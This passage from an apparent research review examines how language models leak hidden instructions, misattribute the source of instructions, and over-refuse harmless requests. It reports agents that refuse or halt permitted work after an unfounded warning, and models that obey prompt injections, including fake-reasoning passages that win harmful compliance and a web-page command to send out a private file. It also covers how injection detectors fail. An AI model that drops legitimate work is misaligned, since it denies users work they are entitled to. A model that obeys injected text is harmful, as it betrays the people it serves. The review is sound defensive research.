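The instruction not to reveal the word helped most models hide it. Without it, readers matched the stories of Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 almost perfectly. For Opus, accuracy was 78 percent with or without the instruction.

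Models could also identify the secrets behind other models' stories. Opus, for example, matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87 percent of the time, better than DeepSeek did. The information must therefore be in the text, and finding it doesn't require a model to recognize its own habits.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each model's score comes from about 420 judgments, but these seem to rest on only 15 stories, one per word. The stories make 105 pairs, and the reader judged each pair four times. A few odd stories could therefore move a score by several points. This matters most for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, whose scores are slightly below chance. Holtzman and West think these models' stories carry an inverted signal. GPT-5.4 also scored below chance with two other word lists, which supports this, but Opus and DeepSeek did no better than GPT-5.4 at reading its stories.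 For the four models that leaked most, the effect persisted with randomly chosen nouns, with scores of 60 to 70 percent.

### Why trying harder backfires

The third column of the table shows accuracy when models were instructed to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. Accuracy fell far below chance for every model except DeepSeek. Asked to hide "patience," for example, Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. The reader looks for the story that resembles the secret, but a story written to avoid the secret resembles it less than one written to hide something else, so the reader tends to choose the wrong story.

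A reader who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right. If the reader is right 25 percent of the time, reversing every answer makes it right 75 percent of the time. Assuming that both kinds of error are equally likely, the information in one answer with accuracy $p$ is

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits},$$

which is 0.19 bits at both 25 and 75 percent, and zero at 50. By this measure GPT-5.4 leaked the most when it tried to hide the word, since reversing its 8.8 percent gives 91.2.

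Reversing the answers works only if the reader knows that the writer was avoiding the word. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy rose above chance for Opus (59.5 percent) and Grok (69.8 percent) but not for the other models they tested. The reader also needs a candidate word, because under the stronger instruction, open guessing found the secret in only 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. The stronger instruction therefore protects a secret from a reader who has no idea what it is, but not from one who wants to confirm a suspicion.

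Avoidance can reveal a secret across several stories even if each one looks innocent. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for each secret except "lighthouse," for which it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) reports the same pattern with numbers. A model told to protect a number tends to leave it out of the numbers it writes, and the omission reveals it. When Opus 4.6 had a long, formal secrecy policy, a trained classifier recovered 64 percent of the digits of two-digit secrets. With a one-line instruction, it recovered 5 percent, no better than guessing. The classifier had been trained on outputs from a third instruction, for which it recovered 43 percent. A mismatch between the instructions might explain the 5 percent, but not why the classifier did better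 on the long policy than on the instruction it was trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

When the prompt also contained other numbers, the classifier recovered only the protected one above chance. Avoidance therefore seems to work the same way for any number but to apply to the one the instruction names. Llama-2's suppressor heads were less selective, since even a passing mention of California activated them.

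### Moving the leak to another word

Holtzman and West also gave each model a decoy, a second word from a different category, and told it to focus on that word instead of the secret and to mention neither. For Llama 4, the leak moved almost entirely to the decoy. The reader's accuracy on the secret fell from 79 to 51 percent, while it matched the decoy to its story 71 percent of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, accuracy on the secret fell by 16 to 19 points. The decoy had little effect on Sonnet's leakage.

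This suggests that the secret shapes a story because it is prominent in the prompt, and that an instruction can make something else more prominent. The process would then be content-agnostic, and any word could have the same influence. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) similarly argues that, in written reasoning, a model told not to reveal an answer stays anchored to it, while a positive goal, such as a structure to follow, draws the model away.

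Holtzman and West attribute the shift to attention, but they did not measure attention, and a second word might weaken the first simply by appearing in the prompt. A control prompt that mentions the decoy without asking the model to focus on it would separate these explanations. They also report that in 75 trials of open guessing, the reader found the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both. This is weak evidence that only one of them influences a given story, because the reader would be expected to find both only once or twice even if the two were unrelated.

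### Where the leak disappears

Short jokes leaked nothing, with accuracy between 46 and 55 percent. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so those jokes could not reveal the secret. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup did leak for most models. Five-paragraph essays are nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked clearly, perhaps because the fixed structure leaves fewer choices.

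Small models leaked little. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version reached 84 percent. Gemma 3 rose from 59 percent with 4 billion parameters to more than 80 percent with 12 billion. If the small models also read their own stories, as was the default, some of this difference may come from poor reading rather than from less leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) avoids that problem by measuring text similarity directly. It found that leakage also tends to rise with size among small Qwen models, though the second-largest model often leaked most.

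Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message increased accuracy for all five models tested, from 78 to 94 percent for DeepSeek and from 42 to 56 percent for GPT-5.4. The secrets were all single words in very short prompts. A long system prompt contains much more that could influence a story, so any one secret in it might leave a weaker trace.

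## Judging whose instruction it is by position and style

The same secret word leaked more from a user's message than from a system prompt, so the source of a text can change what a model does with it. Developers want the source to matter for instructions, and they train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool outputs, such as web pages and emails that the model retrieves.

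Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, state the rule formally. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of all instructions in a conversation and $\ell_i$ is the rank of the source of instruction $i$, the model should follow

$$\mathcal{A} = \{\, i \in \mathcal{I} \;:\; \text{no conflicting } j \in \mathcal{I} \text{ has } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \,\}.$$

A model is supposed to follow an instruction unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranking source. To apply this rule, the model has to identify the source of each instruction, which only the tags in the chat template mark. If it fails to track the source, it may treat a command on a web page as a request from the user, which would explain many prompt injections.

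The source of a text doesn't by itself determine whether the text is an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email in which a stranger asks when a company will release its next model. The email is only something to report if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it becomes a request if the user wants the model to answer new emails. That request conflicts with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details with outsiders. Following the instruction hierarchy therefore takes content-specific judgment as well as a reliable record of who said what.

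### Shortcuts that look like role separation

A model might resist a prompt injection because the command came from a low-ranking source, or because it is worded like a typical attack. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these explanations, since the attacks always appear in low-ranking text. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on Wallace's, then tested it with system prompts that contained restrictions, such as telling a finance assistant not to recommend investments. They added a sentence canceling the restriction, either in the user's message or in the system prompt.

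Only the developer has the authority to cancel the restriction, so the model should refuse less often when the sentence canceling it is in the system prompt than when it is in the user's message. The original GPT-3.5 refused 74 percent of the time when the sentence was in the system prompt and 100 percent when it was in the user's message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.2 and 99.8 percent, so training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence. The test used only 50 prompts, and refusing isn't clearly wrong here, because it is strange for a system prompt to impose a rule and then cancel it.

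Wang and colleagues then designed a cleaner experiment with Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in which the system prompt always contains the task and the user's message is always data. They fine-tuned the models on roughly 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples. For instance, the system prompt might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical," not an answer to the user's question. They tested the models with attacks on a password checker, taken from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust. The fine-tuning data contained no attacks, so the models could not pass by memorizing what attacks look like.

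| Attacks that Llama-3 8B resisted | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, forcing access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The first round of fine-tuning helped a lot, but some simple attacks still worked. In one, the user asked for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks in the system prompts used for training. To test whether the model was relying on the type of task, the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. If the model had been judging instructions by their source, it would have switched tasks, but its answers stayed largely the same. It had apparently learned which kinds of task count as instructions. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed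 this shortcut and produced the results in the last column.

The improved model also resisted far fewer attacks when the system prompt opened with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant," before the key instruction. Putting the same remarks after the key instruction had much less effect. Many real system prompts open with such remarks, so this weakness could easily matter in practice.

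The researchers measured the effect with a system prompt that asks whether the user's text contains a password. The model should answer yes or no, but the user's text tries to elicit some other word, so the scores for the first token show which instruction the model favors. With nothing inserted before the key instruction, the model passed every time. Inserting a few sentences of general remarks there lowered the pass rate to below 50 percent, and adding more sentences lowered it further.

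The meaning of the remarks could distract the model, so Wang and colleagues inserted empty tokens instead. In a third version, they changed only the position numbers, which encode where each token stands. As the key instruction moved away from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as privileged. The third version is the best evidence that position matters, because no word in the prompt changed.

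The fine-tuned model seems to treat whatever comes first as authoritative and everything after it alike, including the rest of the system prompt. This content-agnostic rule fits the training data perfectly as long as the key instruction comes first. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretrained models are already good at marking the first tokens of a text, but that their training data contained few role tags. Widening the gap between the position numbers of the system prompt and the user's message during training weakened both shortcuts.

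However, the fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it could alter which tokens the attention heads attend to but not what they copy from those tokens. Training all the weights might produce a different rule. The experiment shows that a model can score well against attacks while using a crude rule, but it doesn't show that commercial models use the same one.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

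Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for a representation of a text's perceived source in models they had not fine-tuned. They trained linear probes to predict a token's role from its activation. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped every passage in the tags of up to five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. Because the words were identical in every version, the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations. With real conversations, the probes could also have learned from style, because a user's text has user tags and also sounds like a user.

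For an activation $h_t$ at token $t$, the probe gives each role $r$ a probability

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}},$$

where the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$ come from training.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent with the correct tags and 83 percent without any tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text.

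A larger test, with 200 real conversations instead of one, gave similar results. The researchers wrapped the user messages in the tags for tool output, as a command hidden in a web page would be. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the messages scored 76 to 88 percent as user text and never more than 20 percent as tool output.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents being tagged as a role and sounding like that role as the same thing, and that style has the larger effect when they conflict. Their results are strong evidence that style dominates the directions the probes measure, but weaker evidence that the model has lost the information in the tags. Suppose a user tag moves an activation by 1 toward "user" and reasoning-like wording moves it by 5 toward "reasoning." The probe will classify the activation as reasoning, but the tag's contribution is still there, and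 a later layer could recover it by correcting for the wording. The tag tokens also remain in the context, where attention heads can read them directly.

Researchers could test this by training a second probe to predict the tags on text in every combination of style and tag. If the probe succeeded, the model would have an accurate record of the source after all, and the failure would be in how later layers use it.

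### From confusion to obedience

If a model mistakes text for its own reasoning, we would expect it to trust that text more than text from someone else. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding passages to the user's message that imitate a model's reasoning and conclude that a harmful request is acceptable. Without these passages, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests. With them, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80 percent, and three versions of GPT-5 complied with 17 to 52 percent.

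The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages with absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible ones. When the researchers had another model reword the passages, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the original imitations scored 79 percent as reasoning, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68 percent. The reworded ones scored 29 percent.

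In these two experiments, compliance barely changed when the argument was replaced and the style kept, but it changed greatly when the style was replaced and the argument kept. A process that judged the argument's content should have produced the opposite pattern. It is less certain that style affects compliance through the perceived role. The imitation could also work like a prefilled answer, by starting a line of reasoning that the model then continues.

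The researchers also tested ordinary prompt injection in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. They told gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, and in some versions the command was attributed to a particular role. In 1,000 attempts, the model followed the command 2 percent of the time when it scored lowest as user text and 70 percent when it scored highest.

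Plain-text claims that the user was speaking tended to raise this score, although the probe was trained only on real tags. The score also predicted success among versions that claimed the same role. In the researchers' regression, a rise of 10 percentage points was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. But the versions differed in wording and format, which could separately affect the score and whether the model complied. Steering the role representation while keeping the text fixed would test this more directly.

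### Position and authority

Models tend to follow system prompts less reliably as the prompts get longer, and the role probes suggest one reason is that models recognize system text partly by how close it is to the start. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the 100th token. In gpt-oss-20b, the system score was close to 100 percent for untagged text at the very beginning but about 5 percent for the real system prompt. The score should have jumped at the system prompt if the model recognized system text by its tags. Even with the system prompt in its usual place, the score fell quickly with distance from the start.

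This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in models they had trained themselves. It isn't surprising, because a system prompt normally comes first, so a model has little reason to learn that the tag matters apart from the position. On 160 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, the ratio of the two role scores predicted which one gpt-oss-20b would follow. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Perceived role therefore helps predict the outcome but leaves much of it unexplained.

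Behavioral studies show that the effect of position varies. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions on harmless matters, such as which file to write to or how to capitalize data fields. They kept the wording of the instructions fixed and varied their position, their role and a label naming their source. Counting models with and without written reasoning separately gives 26 configurations.

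When two conflicting lines were in one message, 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23 to 63 percent did. When a system prompt at the start conflicted with a later message, the Qwen 3 models followed the system prompt in 6 to 17 percent of conflicts and the Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 percent. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the system prompt in 63 and 76 percent.

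Models did not favor the first line across messages, so authority does not simply decline with distance from the start. In ordinary conversation, a later message often corrects an earlier one, and Laddha and colleagues suggest that models may read a line after the task as a correction too. That is reasonable between equals, but a system prompt is supposed to keep its authority over later messages.

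The researchers also sent the same policy either as a real system message or as labeled text in a user's message. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, the policy won less often when it was a real system message. This held in all 26 configurations, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points. The system message also contains the tool definitions, so the comparison changed the text around the policy as well as its role.

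When the policy came last, gpt-oss models followed it in 88 percent of conflicts if it was in a developer message, and in 54 to 63 percent if the same text was in a user message. The role tags therefore clearly affect behavior, even though Ye and colleagues found that style overrides them in the same family of models. Both results can be correct. A line about capitalization doesn't sound much like any particular role, so its style does little to counteract the tags.

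### The distraction effect

Prompt injection also changes where a model attends. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with and without an injected command. At the last token of the prompt, certain attention heads normally attend to the original instruction, but they shift to the injected command when there is one. This "distraction effect" was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

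Their detector looks for it in a few heads. Let $A_h$ be the total attention that head $h$ gives to the original instruction from the last token. The researchers measured it on 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected command, and kept the heads for which

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} \;>\; \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\,\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $A_h$. In Llama-3 8B, only about 0.3 percent of heads passed. The average of $A_h$ over these heads is the focus score, and a low score indicates an attack. On two collections of prompts, the method had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Since the researchers had chosen the heads with one crude attack, the effect seemed to be independent of what the injected command said.

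The effect resembles the way an optimized suffix dominates the information that reaches the template tokens. But a model has to attend to any instruction it follows, including a legitimate one, so distraction can accompany a successful injection without explaining why the model treated the injected command as authoritative.

Two papers from October 2026 tested whether the effect is as general as it first appeared. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran the detector on the same five models, but in agent tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the commands are buried in long tool results such as bank records and workplace messages. On two other benchmarks it was 0.72 and 0.89.

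The attention patterns in AgentDojo still contained useful information, since a classifier that weighted all the heads reached 0.94 when trained on examples from the same benchmark. In Qwen2 1.5B, though, its weights were almost unrelated to those learned from other data (cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17). About 42 percent of the heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack, the opposite of distraction. The researchers had only 51 AgentDojo examples for training and testing, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a drop from 0.97 to 0.57 is still hard to reconcile with a universal effect.

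In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested newer models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, on single prompts with a clear boundary between the task and outside content. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts and separated the attacks the model obeyed from those that failed. The table shows the AUROC of three of their five detectors. PIShield is a probe trained to recognize that a prompt contains an injection, and the role probe measures how much the outside content resembles system text.

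| Detector | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Distraction evidently still occurs in newer models, mainly when an attack works. Kawasaki and Lee did not separate attacks by outcome, so some of the drop they found may come from injections that the models ignored. The opposite pattern for PIShield suggests that models often resist the injections they represent most clearly as injections.

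The groups of attacks also differed in wording. Gupta and Tembey had rewritten some failed attacks until they worked, which could make the successful attacks easier to detect. These rewritten attacks made up 41 percent of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7 percent of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large for Qwen, so the rewriting can't be the main reason for it.

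### Knowing the source and obeying anyway

Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a failure of perception. Alternatively, a model may often identify the source correctly but give it too little weight. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from Dong and colleagues that fits the second explanation. The study examined 634 turns in which Qwen3 8B had encountered an injection and a probe on its activations had detected it. In 47 percent of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did not defend against it.

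Kariyappa and Suh used the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to locate where the models failed to follow the instruction hierarchy. An evaluator model sorted the violations into three types: the model overlooked a relevant instruction, resolved the conflict wrongly, or reached the right decision but gave an answer that violated the hierarchy. When Qwen failed on format conflicts, it mostly resolved the conflict wrongly if the two instructions were close together, and increasingly overlooked the system prompt as more conversation separated them. When it failed on safety tasks, it again mostly resolved the conflict wrongly, while most of Claude's failures came after correct reasoning. In one case, a model's reasoning included the rule that its answer must not contain a secret code, but the model then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode with the secret code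 included.

In another of their experiments, a system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. With one unrelated exchange in between, Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7 percent of the time, and with eight it never did. When the researchers asked it whether the messages conflicted or whether an answer broke the rules, it was right almost every time. The model still had the information but didn't use it when it wrote the answer.

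Kariyappa and Suh therefore had models check their own inputs or drafts for such conflicts. The better check reduced violations on format tasks by 81 to 99 percent in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In a separate test of GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86 percent against fixed attacks but only 45 percent against attacks adapted to the defense.

This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it computes. The category of wrongly resolved conflicts also includes some failures of perception, in which the model attributes an instruction to the wrong source. In tests like the English and French one, the user's request sounds like a user's request, so its style would not cause confusion. Those failures may have a different cause from the ones Ye and colleagues studied.

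*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer was the most common failure in eight of nine models. In Qwen3.5 9B, it accounted for 81 percent of failures, compared with 12 percent for resolving the conflict wrongly. But an answer counted as correct only if it matched the complete target, so this category would also include cases where a model chose the right task but made a mistake in it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the hierarchy than it seems.

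Writing each instruction's priority into the text gives another way to separate the explanations, because the model then doesn't need the tags to rank the instructions. Laddha and colleagues labeled each instruction with a priority number and told the models that lower numbers take priority. Even with only two priority levels, no model followed the ranking in at least 95 percent of its usable replies. Written reasoning helped most models. Among Qwen3.5 122B's replies that followed one of the instructions, it raised the share that followed the higher-priority one from 76 to 95 percent. Part of the problem is therefore that models fail to apply a ranking even when the prompt states it. However, some of the failures were replies that followed none of the instructions, and these don't show that a model preferred the wrong source.

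Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured how much authority a model gives to the system prompt itself. They used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in prose or in JSON, a data format, and computed

$$\Delta = P(\text{follows system} \mid \text{system against user}) - P(\text{follows first} \mid \text{both in the user's message}).$$

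The difference was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B and −0.29 for Llama-3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of conflicts. Llama may detect system text and give it less weight, since a model that couldn't detect the role at all should score close to zero. But its negative score could also come from message boundaries, because the two conditions also differ in whether the instructions share a message. In the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, splitting two lines across messages lowered the first line's share by 20 to 61 points, which is enough to produce a score like Llama's without any detection of role.

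Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used a probe on Llama's activations to predict, with 97 percent accuracy, which instruction the model would follow. Predictions based only on the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the prompts were 80 percent accurate. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so it may detect a choice the model has already made. Its accuracy doesn't show that Llama recognized which instruction had authority.

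Both explanations probably describe real failures. Role confusion is best supported when text imitates a trusted source, and weak enforcement when the conflict is open and the model can describe it correctly. We don't know how much each contributes to failures in the strongest models. Outside researchers can't run role probes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3, the newest closed models in these studies, because they have no access to the activations.

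### One direction for following instructions?

In many models, refusal of harmful requests depends on a dominant direction in the model's activations. If following the higher-ranking instruction also depended on a single direction, researchers could strengthen the whole instruction hierarchy with one vector, and an attacker with access to the weights could remove it just as easily.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues searched for such a direction in Llama-3.1 8B using four conflicts over format and style. They trained a separate probe for each conflict and added its direction to the activations. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13 percent of its coherent answers. At the same steering strength, the four separate directions gave 11 to 26 percent, while their average gave 40 percent. Adding the average at a higher strength gave 53 percent. The direction that best separated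 answers that followed the system prompt from those that didn't reached only 16 percent, which is another case where a direction worked well as a probe but poorly for steering.

The success of the average suggests that the conflicts are similar in some ways but not all. Each conflict had two versions, depending on which instruction was in the system prompt, and steering had almost no effect in two of the eight versions. The average may also not work on other conflicts, because the researchers tested it on the same four they used to build it.

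Zeng (2025) found in *Who is In Charge?* that models represent conflicts between a system prompt and a user in a different subspace from conflicts that involve social cues, such as expertise or consensus. Steering with vectors derived from the social cues made models follow instructions from any role more. This kind of steering would do little to protect a system prompt, because it doesn't make a model better at choosing whose instructions to follow.

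Representations of the instructions themselves seem to be even more specific. *SAIF* (2025), which steers models with features from sparse autoencoders, reports that effective control requires several features with carefully chosen weights. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined OLMo 2 and found that instructions for different tasks form separate clusters at the last token of the instruction. They copied these activations into runs where the instruction was missing, to see whether the model could still do the task. Copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of copying each layer alone:

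$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j),$$

where $f$ is the improvement from copying the activations $x$ at layers $i$ and $j$. They studied what an instruction says, not who has the authority to give it. If authority works in a similar way, a search that tests one direction in one layer at a time, like the one that found the refusal direction, could miss much of the mechanism.

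## Refusals and alarms set off by surface cues

Surface features can make a model refuse a harmless request, just as style and position can make it follow a stranger's instructions. In 2023, Llama-2 70B treated the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" as a request for illegal drugs. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts made by changing a few words.

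With Meta's original system prompt, Llama-2 fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partially refused another 22 percent. Without it, the figures were 14 and 16 percent. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised full refusals of harmful questions from 24 to 88 percent, but also raised full refusals of harmless ones from 1 to 10 percent. Steering a model toward refusal also affects both harmful and harmless requests.

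Röttger and colleagues blamed *lexical overfitting*, in which a model reacts to certain words rather than to the meaning of the whole prompt. Some of Llama-2's answers don't quite fit this explanation, because the model recognized the harmless context and still refused. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, for example, it declined to give advice on hurting people "whether in a video game or in real life."

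Recent models rarely refuse the harmless questions in XSTest. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of them. The same models refused 6 to 33 percent of OR-Bench-Hard and 15 to 45 percent of FalseReject, two newer collections of harmless prompts. XSTest has been public for three years, so developers may have trained on similar questions.

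Some of these refusals now come from outside the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent of prompts itself, and a separate classifier run by Anthropic blocked another 17.4 percent. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that nearly all questions from a test of rare-disease diagnosis triggered a block before Claude Fable 5 wrote anything, while three other models refused none of them. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 12 harmless biology prompts 92 percent of the time. These results show that over-refusal persists in some fields, but they don't show that vocabulary causes it, because a developer might deliberately accept many false alarms in biology.

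### How much one word can do

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured the effect of single words on refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Appending one harm-related word unrelated to the request raised the refusal rate on 130 harmful prompts by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that a model refused, replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2.

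The synonym test is better evidence of a surface effect than appending a word, which changes the text's meaning and may reasonably affect a model's response. In a related test on harmless prompts, one model treated the appended word as part of the request in nearly all of its refusals. Replacing a word with a synonym mostly preserves the request's meaning, although the researchers relied on language models to confirm this. Similar replacements lowered refusal of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points, so some correct refusals also depend on wording.

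To see what different words have in common, the researchers appended 24 harm-related words and 24 neutral ones to 96 prompts. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, they took the difference in activations at the end of the chat template and split it into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift shared by all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is what remains. In Qwen3.5 4B, the shared shift made up 30 percent of the squared length of the differences, twice as much as the part that depended on the word. At the appended word, 70 to 88 percent of the squared length was specific to the word, and this part barely predicted refusal. The model therefore represents the word first, and later layers turn it into a fairly general shift toward refusal. Adding the shared shift to the activations raised refusal in all eight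 models.

This push doesn't seem to require extra attention to the alarming word. The last template tokens attended to that word no more than to its neutral counterpart, and late-layer MLPs contributed 73 percent of the shift. Researchers have checked this in only one model.

In at least one comparison, content still affected refusals more than vocabulary did. Kwon sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. In a regression, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170 and alarming words by about 9. But the groups came from different datasets, so other differences in style may have inflated the effect of content.

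Over-refusal also depends on the task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that, in Llama-3.1 8B, the representations of harmless requests the model refused stayed close to those of other requests for the same task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. The direction that separated refused requests from answered ones varied between tasks. Removing the general refusal direction suppressed these mistaken refusals less than it suppressed justified ones.

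Safety training can create such associations because harmful examples also contain harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that no longer refused requests and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They then rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless, for example by changing a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet to one about retrieving them legally. The model refused 4 percent of the rewritten requests before fine-tuning and 71 percent afterward. When the researchers reworded these requests to resemble the originals less, the fine-tuned model refused 45 percent.

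This training was unusually crude, since in another test a model trained with generic harmless examples refused 96 percent of school math problems. Replacing about 22,000 of those examples with 248 harmless ones that resembled the harmful requests reduced the refusal rate to 1 percent.

### Forcing a safety response

Sensitivity to surface cues can be exploited in both directions. Suppose a model refuses when

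$$c + u > \theta,$$

where $c$ depends on the content of a request, $u$ depends on surface cues and $\theta$ is a threshold. Let $c$ be 1 for a harmless request and 5 for a harmful one, and let $\theta$ be 3. An attacker who can change $u$ by up to 3 can raise the harmless request to 4 and force a refusal, or lower the harmful one to 2 and prevent a refusal.

Lowering the threshold to 1.5 protects against the second attack, but a change of little more than 0.5 is then enough to force a refusal. Extra caution reduces one error but increases the other, while making the model less sensitive to $u$ reduces both. Llama-2 had this kind of weakness when a passing mention of California stopped it from giving a permitted answer.

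A forced refusal can do harm when an agent has work to finish and no user is watching. Agents already tend to hold back too much. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0 percent of the cases where they should have held back.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, November 2026) tested whether an outsider could make agents stop legitimate work. The main experiment used 51 tasks from a benchmark of when agents should and shouldn't act. Xiao placed an unfounded warning in material that the agent had to read but had no reason to trust. Official records showed no problem, so the agent should have completed the task, checking the records first if necessary. Xiao counted a task as blocked if the agent completed it without the warning but not with it.

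A second prompt told the agents to put caution first. A third prompt, used on 15 of the tasks, told them to check a warning against official records or the material itself before stopping. This version also labeled how trustworthy each source was.

| Agent | Blocked, ordinary prompt | Blocked, cautious prompt | Completed despite warning, cautious prompt | Completed despite warning, source check |
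|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 13% | 100% |

The cautious prompt hurt Gemini's performance the most, although Gemini had been the least affected by the warnings. Without a warning, Gemini completed 96 percent of tasks under either prompt, so an ordinary test would have shown no harm from the extra caution. GPT-5.4's completion rate fell even without warnings, from 88 to 71 percent.

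In one case, DeepSeek reported that the official record listed a document as approved with no restrictions, which conflicted with the warning, but it still treated the warning as authoritative. The agent had the information it needed but gave it too little weight, like the models that identify an instruction's source and still follow the instruction.

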